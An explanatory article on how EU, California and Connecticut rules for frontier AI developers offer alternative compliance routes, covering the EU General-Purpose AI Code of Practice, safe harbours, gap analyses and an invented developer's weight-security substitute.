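# Comply-or-explain and equivalence routes in frontier AI regulation

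## How a law can offer more than one way to comply

Comply-or-explain rules and equivalence routes give firms some choice over how they meet a regulation. An authority publishes or endorses one method, usually in a code or a technical standard, and a firm may use that method or, under stated conditions, another. Company law, banking, aviation, nuclear power and medical devices have had such arrangements for decades. Since August 2025, the European Union has applied one to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California and Connecticut have enacted loosely similar provisions.

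The EU's AI Act places safety and security duties on providers of models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that a company that has crossed this threshold with a model deployed in the EU must meet the duties unless the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, grants a waiver. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a "frontier developer" by the use of more than 10^26 operations (archived copy of the statute in AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), so a firm can have duties under the EU Act but none under SB 53.

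The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code) is a voluntary document that describes how to meet the European duties. A developer that signs the Code, or one of its chapters, is a signatory. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs of the safety and security chapter write that it specifies "a way of complying", which implies that other ways are possible. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the Act's rules for general-purpose models, calls a code a temporary tool for use until harmonised standards exist. These are technical standards that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request.

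### Seven parts and an invented case

Every law that offers more than one way to comply has the same parts: a binding duty, a recognised method of meeting it, an alternative, someone to judge the alternative, a test, a burden of proof and a sanction. They are easiest to see in a made-up case.

Suppose a law's only provision on theft requires frontier developers to protect their models' weights adequately. Weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. The provision is the binding duty, but it doesn't define "adequately", so developers and inspectors have to guess what it means. The regulator therefore endorses a code. For one measure in the code, the recognised method is to have two employees approve every access to the weights, and the stated purpose is to prevent any employee acting alone from taking them.

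A developer called Norvale finds the recognised method unworkable because its engineers touch the weights hundreds of times a day. It proposes capping outgoing traffic instead. Norvale's weights fill two terabytes, and the machines that hold them can send out no more than 100 kilobytes a second in total, which is enough for text replies to customers. Copying the weights over the network would take about 231 days, and security staff check for unexplained traffic every morning. The regulator decides whether the alternative is equivalent, meaning that it achieves at least the outcome the recognised method aims for.

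The regulator's engineer asks what would stop one employee from walking out with a disk, since the cap would not. Norvale answers that nobody can enter the machine hall alone, but it has only three months of door records and has never hired anyone to attempt a theft. Whether this is enough depends on who carries the burden of proof, meaning who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is not good enough. If Norvale carries the burden, the doubt counts against it, and it must find better evidence or adopt two-person approval. If the regulator carries it, Norvale can keep the cap until the regulator shows that it fails. The sanction, perhaps a fine or an order to withdraw the model, matters only once this is settled.

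The regulator can be wrong in either direction. It may accept the cap and learn that it was inadequate only when the stolen weights turn up abroad. It may also reject the cap and push Norvale into a routine in which tired colleagues approve each other's requests without reading them, which would protect the weights less well than the cap. A well-drafted law settles in advance who is responsible if the regulator wrongly accepts the cap, and in particular whether Norvale can cite the regulator's approval as a defence after a theft.

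The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lets a signatory depart from certain listed security measures if it puts in place others that "achieve the respective mitigation objectives" and justifies the substitution in a report to the AI Office. The signatory also writes its own "Security Goal", which names the kinds of attacker it means to stop. The goal must cover at least outsiders not backed by a state, as well as insiders, but above that minimum the developer helps set the standard it must meet.

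### Three designs

The parts can go together in several ways, and discussions of AI law often run three of the resulting designs together.

| Part | Comply or explain | Safe harbour with alternative means | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duty | To follow the code or publish reasons for departing from it | The underlying duty, on either route | The accepting authority's duty |
| Recognised method | A code | A code or standard | The accepting authority's own rules |
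| Alternative | Anything, with a reason | A method of the firm's own | Another authority's rules |
| Judge | Investors, customers, the press | A regulator, then perhaps a court | The accepting authority |
| Test | Whether the reason persuades its readers | Whether the method meets the duty | Whether the two sets of rules match closely enough |
| Burden of proof | None in law | Usually on the firm | Depends on the scheme |
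| Sanction | Lost confidence; a legal penalty only for silence or falsehood | Fine or order | Fine or order for breaking the substituted rules |

Under comply or explain, the law need not require what a code recommends. For example, a governance code may advise against having the same person as chair and chief executive. A listed company that does so anyway breaks no rule as long as it discloses the fact and gives its reasons. Shareholders can then sell their shares, vote against the directors or do nothing. "The measure was too expensive for a company of our size" is an adequate explanation if investors accept it.

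Under a safe harbour with alternative means, a firm that says it has not complied and gives its reasons is close to admitting a breach. The duty binds the firm whichever route it takes, and a firm that leaves the recognised route must show the regulator that its own measures meet the duty. The EU's arrangement is of this kind, though the word "explain" can make it sound like comply-or-explain. The European Commission expects a developer outside the Code to "explain" how its measures ensure compliance, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's measures one by one. The explanation goes to the AI Office, not to the market, and the AI Office is backed by powers to demand information, test the model, order changes and impose fines.

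Under recognition, one authority compares another's rules with its own and, if they are close enough, accepts compliance with them instead. SB 53 allows this for the reporting of serious incidents. According to the text at AGORA, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal rules that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer that declares its intention to follow the federal rules counts as complying with the state's to the extent that it meets them, and a breach of the federal rules is also a breach of the state's. This can spare developers a second set of paperwork, but it doesn't help a developer with a new safety method unless the other authority's rules allow that method.

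Real statutes mix these designs. SB 53 also requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework describing how they approach catastrophic risk, including how they incorporate national and international standards. If they materially change the framework, they must publish a justification within 30 days. This resembles comply or explain, since the developer chooses the content and the public can read it. But the developer must then follow what it has published, which makes its own explanation binding. Kodama and Chen note that failing to do so can cost up to $1 million per violation.

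### How much protection a safe harbour gives

A safe harbour is a rule under which a firm that follows specified measures counts as compliant or receives more lenient treatment. Safe harbours vary widely in how much protection they give.

At the weak end, following the measures is merely evidence, to which a judge gives whatever weight seems right. The Code claims no more for itself: among its stated objectives is the recognition that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Connecticut has gone lower still. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), a pilot scheme beginning in July 2027 will let up to five approved private organisations verify AI models against standards for preventing harm. A developer may show its verification to a court only when a private party sues over injury or property damage, and only for the risks that the verification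 covered. Against the attorney general or a state agency it is inadmissible and creates no "presumption, inference or defense". A developer that acted recklessly, misled its verifier or ignored a required correction loses even this. (Virginia sometimes appears beside Connecticut in accounts of such schemes, but the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* only orders a study of the idea.)

A lower fine is worth more to a firm that expects enforcement action. The firm remains liable, but the authority reduces the penalty. The European Commission has indicated that it may treat commitments carried out under the Code as a mitigating factor. Its fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the ceiling is €1.5 billion, so even a modest reduction could save a large sum. But the Commission has not promised a reduction,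 so signatories cannot count on a particular amount. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "safe harbor" for a somewhat different arrangement, which rewards firms for looking for breaches rather than for following a method. Firms that discover their own violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them can receive reduced penalties or immunity, with exceptions for some serious or bad-faith cases.

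Under a rebuttable presumption, the law assumes that the firm did its duty unless someone proves otherwise. A committee draft of the Connecticut General Assembly's *SB 2* (2024) would have given AI developers a rebuttable presumption, in enforcement actions by the state, that they had used reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The EU equivalent is the presumption of conformity, which attaches to harmonised standards. The Commission's guidelines expressly contrast it with the effect of a code. If Norvale had used two-person approval under such a presumption and its weights had still been stolen, the regulator would have had to show that the protection was inadequate, and the theft alone might not have been enough to show that.

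Protecting those who take the recognised route also makes the alternative less attractive. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) quotes Gornet and Maxwell's observation about other European product rules that the presumption "renders any other means of achieving compliance more costly and time-consuming". A legislature can leave the alternative legally open and still make it too expensive or slow for nearly everyone by giving strong protection to those who follow the standard.

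Full immunity bars a claim even where the firm was careless. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes the most detailed version for frontier AI. A government commission would license private bodies to set standards and audit developers once a year. Certified developers would be immune from all tort claims (civil suits for injury or damage) arising from other people's misuse of their models. They would lose this immunity for recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, and it would not cover harm from their own use of a model, such as when a model escapes from an internal deployment. The paper also considers a weaker form, a rebuttable presumption against all tort claims, but notes that some firms might then decline to take part.

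Strong protection attracts firms, but it also prevents lawsuits that might have exposed a poor standard. To address this, the proposal lets the commission revoke a negligent body's licence. Every developer the body has certified then loses its protection, which discourages developers from all choosing the most lenient body. This is a serious deterrent, although in the proposal's own illustration the commission revokes the licence after a major harm.

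In AI policy, "safe harbour" can also refer to legal protection for outside researchers who test a company's models for flaws and might otherwise be sued or lose their accounts. This protection does not affect how a developer complies with a safety law.

### Why legislators leave the method open

The usual reason for offering more than one way to comply is that AI changes quickly. The EU enacted the AI Act in June 2024, its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their providers dates from August 2026. A list of required safety techniques written in June 2024 would have been more than two years old before the Commission could enforce it with fines. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta, attributes the EU's choice of broad duties and a flexible code to the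 newness of generative AI. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar point in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill. He wrote that a framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", as quoted in a California Assembly analysis. A broad duty on its own would rarely need updating, but firms would not know how to meet it. A code gives them specific measures to follow and is easier to revise than a statute, and an alternative route lets them use methods that the code's drafters had not thought of.

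Another reason to leave the method of compliance open is political. CSIS observes that industry prefers flexible frameworks that let companies make decisions suited to their own products and business models, and that the most demanding American bills have failed while milder ones have passed. An open method can therefore satisfy both people who expect better techniques and people who hope for cheaper ones. The Code's recitals reflect the expectation of better techniques. They treat alternatives that are more efficient and have "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" as advances that merit consideration for wider adoption, provided that the developer can demonstrate those outcomes.

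That proviso matters because Norvale's traffic cap might be an improvement that other developers should copy, or a convenience that leaves a gap in protection. In practice, do alternative routes bring in better safety methods or weaker ones? And how can a regulator tell which kind a particular alternative is?

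## What signing the EU code gives a frontier developer

Signing the EU's Code gives a developer a simpler relationship with the regulator and possibly a lower fine, but no legal presumption that it has met its legal obligations. These benefits are smaller than some commentators have reported. Their size matters because what a developer gains from the recognised route affects how often anyone tries another. Norvale, the invented developer, would have little reason to propose its traffic cap if following the recognised code protected it completely.

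### The duty, the Code and what may replace it

The AI Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs the code. Article 53(1) covers all providers of general-purpose models, with partial exemptions for open-source releases. They must document the model, inform the companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55(1) adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The level of security required depends on the meaning of "adequate", which the Act does not define.

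Article 53(4) of the AI Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published", and Article 55(2) repeats the rule for the systemic-risk duties. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal commentary from early 2025, calls that phrase a sword of Damocles because a standard could supersede the Code. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

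A harmonised standard has a stronger effect than a code. Under Article 40, a provider that complies with one gains a presumption of conformity, but only for the duties the standard covers. For example, complying with a cybersecurity standard would not create a presumption that a developer had met its duty to evaluate its model.

No harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists yet. Torchio and Goodger (2025) wrote in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* that outside bodies were still developing the technical standards. Those bodies have fallen behind even on standards for high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act that includes some biometric systems. That delay was one reason the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The Omnibus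 also tells the Commission to request more standards "without undue delay", but only for high-risk systems that must also satisfy other EU product laws, so frontier developers may wait a long time for a standard that covers their models.

If the Commission requests a standard and the standards bodies fail to deliver a satisfactory one, Article 41 lets the Commission write a substitute, called common specifications. Following them also gives a presumption of conformity. A provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution complies "to a level at least equivalent", which sounds stricter than the "adequate" means of compliance that the Act asks of developers outside the Code.

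Article 56(9) contains a different fallback in case the Code itself fails. The Commission could have imposed common rules on all providers if no code had been ready by 2 August 2025. The drafters missed the Act's 2 May deadline but finished on 10 July. *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, a copy of the amended article, confirms that the Commission can still impose common rules if the regulator finds a code inadequate.

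| Instrument | Articles | Effect for a developer | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | 53(4), 55(2), 56 | A way to demonstrate compliance | In use |
| Harmonised standard | 40 | Presumption of conformity for the duties it covers | None for general-purpose models |
| Common specifications | 41 | Presumption of conformity; a departure must be at least equivalent | None for general-purpose models |
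| Common rules | 56(9) | Apply to every provider | None; the Commission would first have to find the Code inadequate |

### How the Omnibus changed Article 56

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and replaced paragraph 6 of Article 56, which governs how the authorities assess a code. Under the original text (SpringLex, 2024), the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, assessed codes together. Now the Commission decides whether codes "cover the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55", taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and must publish its assessment. The Commission and the Board still monitor whether participants achieve a code's objectives. The switch from "AI Office" to "Commission" matters little, because the Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission. The more significant change is that the Board now advises on an assessment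 it used to make jointly with the AI Office.

The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a binding measure that would have given the code "general validity" within the Union. The meaning of that term was unclear, and *The AI Act's GPAI Code* offers two readings. General validity might have made the Code binding on developers that never signed it, much as German practice extends a collective labour agreement to a whole sector. Or it might only have confirmed that the Code counted in every member state. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* treats the endorsement of August 2025 as having conferred general validity. But that endorsement was an opinion, and under the Act only an implementing act could confer general validity.

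The result is slightly odd. The Commission can no longer extend a good code to everyone, but it can still impose common rules on everyone if it finds the code inadequate. The amendment also left a loose end. Articles 53(4) and 55(2), which the Omnibus did not touch, still refer to developers that do not adhere to "an approved code of practice", although the formal approval procedure has gone. Recital 41 of the Omnibus deals with this by explaining that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". (It cites Article 54(2) where it evidently means 55(2).)

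### The benefits of following the Code

The European Commission described the benefits of signing in paragraphs 94 to 100 of its July 2025 guidelines. The main one is that its officials will concentrate on whether a signatory adheres to the Code. Suppose Norvale signs and adopts two-person approval. An official can ask for the access logs and check that each entry has two names. If Norvale stays outside the Code with its traffic cap, the official has to understand the network, the door records and how they fit together before forming any view. The Commission expects developers outside the Code to explain their measures, and it warns, for much the same reason, that they may receive more requests for information and for access to test their models.

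The European Commission also promises signatories "increased trust" because they will be open about their measures. A developer probably could not enforce this promise in court, but it may influence whom officials question first. The Commission's *General FAQ* on signing says that if a signatory has not carried out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office will treat it as acting in good faith and help it to catch up. The FAQ gives the example of cybersecurity measures that take time to install.

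Signing may also reduce a fine, but the guidelines tie the reduction to commitments "implemented in line with" the Code, so a signature alone is not enough. Article 101 of the Act, on fines, directs the Commission to take account of commitments made in codes but does not say they must lower the penalty. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* warns that signatories may face additional penalties for breaking their commitments. That risk may be small, since the guidelines mention only mitigation. Still, a developer that promised a measure in writing and then skipped it will struggle to argue that it didn't know what the law expected.

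Signing the Code does not remove any of the Commission's enforcement powers, which have applied to signatories and other providers alike since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026. Companies that build products on a signatory's model can also file complaints against the signatory. The benefits of signing exist only under the AI Act, so they do not apply when a publisher sues over training data or a victim seeks damages.

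Signing also doesn't settle what a developer must do to follow the Code. The law firm Paul, Weiss observes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the final version gives less detail than earlier drafts on what a developer's risk framework should contain, and relies more on general principles. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8. Under this commitment, a developer must assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The report analyses the commitment's wording, context and purpose, and ends with a checklist. If a commitment about assigning responsibilities needs this much interpretation, a signatory cannot always be sure that it has complied with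 the Code, let alone with the Act.

### Why there is no presumption of conformity

Two sources overstate the legal effect of following the Code. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* claims that once the authorities have found a code adequate, signatories can use their adherence as a presumption of conformity. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a wiki entry, similarly says that regulators will treat a provider that follows the Code as having met the Act's duties.

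Under paragraph 100 of the Commission's guidelines, only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, and the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Neither fully settles the law, because the guidelines do not bind providers, only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Code's drafters had no power to decide its legal effect. The Omnibus is much better evidence. In recital 41, Parliament and the Council state that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital creates no rights or duties of its own, but this one shows how the legislators understood Article 56, and they gave it as their reason for abolishing formal approval. The 2025 commentary's error is understandable because it appeared before any of these texts.

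The two arrangements are easy to confuse because they can seem the same from day to day. If officials check only whether a signatory follows the Code, a developer that does so will seldom have to prove anything more. The difference would emerge if thieves took Norvale's weights despite two-person approval. Under the Code, the AI Office would have no presumption to overcome, so it would weigh Norvale's logs as evidence for the company and the theft as evidence against it.

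This also explains why lawyers and officials seem to disagree about legal certainty. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) advises clients that the Code does not provide legal certainty. According to Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories more legal certainty than it promises developers that show compliance in other ways. Both can be right, because the Commission is only comparing signatories with other developers.

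### How the Commission judged the Code

Developers can rely on the Code because the authorities compared its text with the Act's and found it adequate. The Commission issued its opinion, C(2025) 5361, on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the Commission considered the Code's twelve commitments alongside the Act's provisions, including the list of required documentation in Annex XI and the duties to report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* quotes the Commission's conclusion that the Code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55.

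The Commission had reservations about the Code. Article 56 calls for codes to include key performance indicators "as appropriate", and this Code has none. An indicator might be the share of simulated attacks that a developer's defences stop. The Commission accepted the Code's reporting commitments as sufficient for the time being. But Werner (2025) notes in *EU Commission Confirms General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Adequate Tool* that it encouraged the drafters of later versions to explore performance metrics and expand reporting. The Commission can also reassess the Code.

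The Commission's opinion left the AI Board to issue its own assessment, and Latham & Watkins date both endorsements to 1 August. The two bodies moved almost as quickly in July 2026 on a separate code for labelling AI-generated content. The Board endorsed the Commission's opinion on that code the day after it was issued, according to the law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

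This kind of comparison can show that the Code has measures addressing each duty, but not how well they work. Two-person approval, for example, would pass because it addresses cybersecurity, even if colleagues approve each other's requests without checking them. A developer proposing an alternative can hardly show that its method matches the Code's results if nobody has measured those results.

### Does the Code narrow the Act?

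Thirteen experts drafted the Code, and more than 1,000 interested parties contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* counts 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and 336 on the second. It also lists four working groups and additional workshops for model providers. The number of safety and security commitments fell from sixteen in the third draft, of March 2025, to ten in the final Code.

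In the spring of 2025, members of the European Parliament and some scholars objected that the drafters were narrowing the law in the third draft's treatment of systemic risk. The Act's definition includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, but the draft put such risks on a list that developers could consider or ignore. Legislators who had negotiated the Act saw this as a constitutional matter as well as a technical one, because Parliament and the member states had decided which risks the most powerful models' developers must address, and appointed experts were making some of them optional.

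The final Code partly answers the objection. Signatories must consider possible risks to fundamental rights and society when they identify the systemic risks their model poses. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer can therefore no longer ignore the other risks entirely, although it still has considerable say in which of them it examines further.

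The Code cannot amend the Act, so a signatory that neglects part of a duty is in breach even if the Code omits that part. But the Commission has told signatories that it will focus on whether they follow the Code, so officials are least likely to check what the Code leaves out. Gaps in the Code can do more damage the more developers benefit from signing it.

*The AI Act's GPAI Code* describes the opposite complaint from developers, who argued that the Code should impose nothing beyond the Act's explicit requirements, while civil society organisations pressed for additions such as mandatory outside assessments. The paper argues that a code can properly include voluntary extras, but that regulators should not enforce them like legal duties, or developers will stop volunteering. The Code's defenders have a good answer to developers, which is that any who find the Code excessive may decline to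 sign and comply in another way. But if the alternatives prove much slower or riskier, an excessive code becomes compulsory in practice.

### Who has signed, and how they can leave

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list is a poor guide to how many frontier developers have joined, because many signatories are smaller companies and the Commission describes the safety and security chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers. A company with no systemic-risk model can still volunteer to follow that chapter if it specifies which of its models the commitment covers.

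A developer can also sign only one chapter, but it then gets the benefits of signing only for the duties that chapter covers. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright duties by alternative adequate means. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories.

The AI Office chairs the signatories' forum, the Signatory Taskforce, which is meant to keep the application of the Code consistent. Because so much of the Code needs interpreting, a seat on the Taskforce may be one of the more useful benefits of signing.

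There is no deadline for joining the Code, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. A developer that withdraws is still bound by the Act, but it loses the benefits of adherence and has to justify its measures in some other way, which is probably laborious. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, with the first review due by the summer of 2027. It will then invite signatories to sign any updated version, and they can refuse. The Commission therefore has to weigh each improvement to the Code against the chance that developers will decline it, which depends on how difficult the Commission makes the alternative route.

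## How a developer that departs from the code shows it complies

A developer that does not follow the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act's duties. Under paragraph 95 of the European Commission's guidelines, it may receive extra requests for information and testing throughout a model's life, because officials will also need to know about later changes to the model.

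The Commission sets no format, length or deadline for the explanation and doesn't offer to approve it in advance. A developer may therefore have to release its model before it knows whether the AI Office considers its measures adequate. It can reduce this uncertainty by talking to the AI Office informally during training, which the Office encourages. It can also point to any technical standards it follows, which the AI Office may take into account. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

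The Commission suggests only one method, a measure-by-measure gap analysis. In the row for two-person approval, Norvale would record that it doesn't use this measure, describe the traffic cap and the guarded machine hall, and argue that together they stop a lone employee from taking the weights. Where Norvale does what the Code asks, a line of evidence is enough. Each departure adds work, so a developer with a really new approach has the most to write. It may argue directly from the Act instead, because the Commission offers the gap analysis only as an example. But officials know the Code well and will probably ask how the argument relates to it.

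### What Meta and xAI have disclosed

Meta is the most prominent developer to have chosen this route. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. He said the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that went far beyond the Act (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The second complaint makes a gap analysis awkward for Meta, which would have to explain why it lacks measures that it believes the Act never required. In July 2026, however, Meta announced that it would sign the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content (Meta, 2026).

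Meta's 8 April announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), introduced a new version of its risk framework and a safety report on the Muse Spark model. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff first predict what a model will be able to do by comparing it with similar models. They then test it, usually without its safeguards, and the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign it a risk level. That level determines which safeguards Meta must put in place before it can consider release. Staff then assess the remaining risk, and one of the two officials decides whether to approve the model.

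In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for use in its Meta AI assistant. A later version, Muse Spark 1.1, reached the "high risk" level before safeguards, though not for loss of control. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the safeguards reduced every risk to "moderate or lower", and Meta released the model.

An outsider can use the framework to sketch part of the gap analysis that Meta might give the AI Office.

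| Subject | The Code | Meta's framework | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; others that the developer identifies | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control | Manipulation and radiological and nuclear risks are outside the three main areas |
| Outside testing | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | External experts "when appropriate" | Meta promises less |
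| Report on each model | To the AI Office by release, almost without redactions | To the public "in a timely manner", with redactions | Different readers and timing |
| Updates | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | When the risk assessment changes materially | Meta sets no fixed interval |
| Description of intended behaviour | In the report to the AI Office | Published, with test results on how well the model conforms | Meta promises more |

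Manipulation is probably the most serious of these gaps, because the Code requires every signatory to assess it. Meta might answer that it covers manipulation outside the framework, in the part of its Muse Spark report that examines the model's general behaviour. It might add that the Act's definition of systemic risk doesn't mention manipulation. The AI Office would then have to decide whether an adequate alternative must cover the Code's list or only the Act's definition.

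Meta wrote these documents for the public, and they do not demonstrate compliance. Neither Meta nor the AI Office appears to have published a gap analysis or any substitute that Meta has submitted.

The Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) correctly noted in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Muse Wonder, Meta's flagship of October 2026, is very likely such a model, in which case Meta owes the documentation whether or not it publishes the weights. A month later, Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, confused this point by suggesting that what Meta owes under the Act depends on publication. Publication would matter more for security, because a model that anyone may download needs no protection from theft, and the Code's security commitments end once the weights are published.

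Meta may soon face these questions in practice. On 30 November 2026, Κωστάκη (2026) reported in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* that the Commission had confirmed Meta had told it about the coming EU release of its Muse agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user.

xAI signed the safety and security chapter, so it needs alternative means only for the duties on documentation and copyright. These are easier to check than Meta's, at least at a basic level, because an official can ask for a document and see whether it exists. xAI does not appear to have explained publicly what its alternative means are. That alone is no sign of a breach, since much of the documentation is for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model. The main exception is the public summary of training data.

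### Departing from a single measure

A signatory can also depart from the European Commission's Code in one place and follow it everywhere else. Measure 6.2 provides for this most clearly, by allowing substitutes for listed security measures. An appendix gives the objective that a substitute for each measure must achieve. Under Measure 7.3, the signatory justifies the substitute in the Model Report that it gives the AI Office for each model.

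Some substitutions are easy to justify. One listed measure is to encrypt stored weights and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip inside a computer. A developer might prefer a separate tamper-resistant device that holds the keys for many machines. The measure's objective is to prevent unauthorised access to the weights in storage and in transit. If the developer can show that the keys never leave the device, a page or two of explanation might be enough.

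Background checks are harder to replace. The Code lists them as a protection against people who take a job to steal a model. A developer in a country that restricts such checks might monitor new staff closely instead. It would struggle to show that monitoring stops as many infiltrators, because nobody has good figures for how many the checks stop. Strictly, it doesn't have to show this, because Measure 6.2 requires the alternative to achieve the objective, not to perform as well as the measure it replaces. Several of the objectives are only to reduce a risk by some unspecified amount, which almost any precaution would do.

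The Security Goal provides a firmer test, because a signatory's measures must together protect against the attackers listed in it. These must include outsiders not backed by a state, whom the Code describes as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with attack infrastructure already in place but no access to the company. A developer could hire a comparable team to try to break in. The result would be better evidence than a written argument, although it would reveal little about protection against insiders.

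(Under the real Code, Norvale's traffic cap would hardly count as a departure. The appendix already mentions limits on the rate of output as a way to make theft harder.)

The AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 working days later. The signatory must send an interim version without delay, but this need not include the security justification. The Code also does not require the signatory to wait for a reply. Officials may therefore discover an inadequate substitution only when the model is already in use.

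Outside security, the Code has fewer fixed methods to depart from. The safety measures it lists, such as filtering training data or teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, are only examples. Signatories must choose "appropriate" measures, a term defined to cover best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. They must be able to justify an innovative choice, but only if the AI Office asks. A signatory may use a method less advanced than the state of the art if it can conclusively rule out the risk that way.

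The Code includes a safe harbour for company organisation. A signatory that follows a specified structure is presumed to have properly defined who is responsible for risk. Among other things, that structure bars the executive who monitors risk from also running research or product development. A company with a different structure can still comply, but it must show without the presumption that it has defined these responsibilities properly.

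Under Recital (f), better alternatives merit consideration for wider adoption. This is a higher standard than Measure 6.2's, and a substitute that merely achieves its objective would not meet it.

But the recital doesn't make anyone responsible for the considering. The evidence will probably be in a confidential report to the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they leave out anything that would weaken security or reveal sensitive commercial information. Other developers may never hear of a better method unless its inventor publishes it or the AI Office raises it, perhaps in the Signatory Taskforce or when reviewing the Code.

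Once a new method is recognised as state of the art, other signatories may have to match it, because the Code often requires them to work at least at that level. This would spread good methods quickly. It would also give competitors a reason to look for flaws in the evidence for a new method, which may be useful.

### Comparing a new model with an old one

Appendix 2 of the Code offers a shortcut that lets a signatory compare models instead of methods. The signatory argues that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one, much as medical device makers in the United States can compare a new device with one already on sale. It makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model might qualify for the shortcut on cyberattacks but not on manipulation.

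The signatory first needs a "safe reference model". This model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. In the second case, the AI Office must also have received the report. The signatory must know the model well, which the Code assumes if the signatory developed it or has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

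The option for older models is generous, because a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it was never assessed under the Code. This probably does little harm, since a new model qualifies only if it is about as weak as the old one.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

1. The signatory does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
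2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on any of the relevant light-weight benchmarks. These are quick standard tests, though they must still be state of the art. The signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, for instance in their design, behaviour or safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

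The signatory must also include "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

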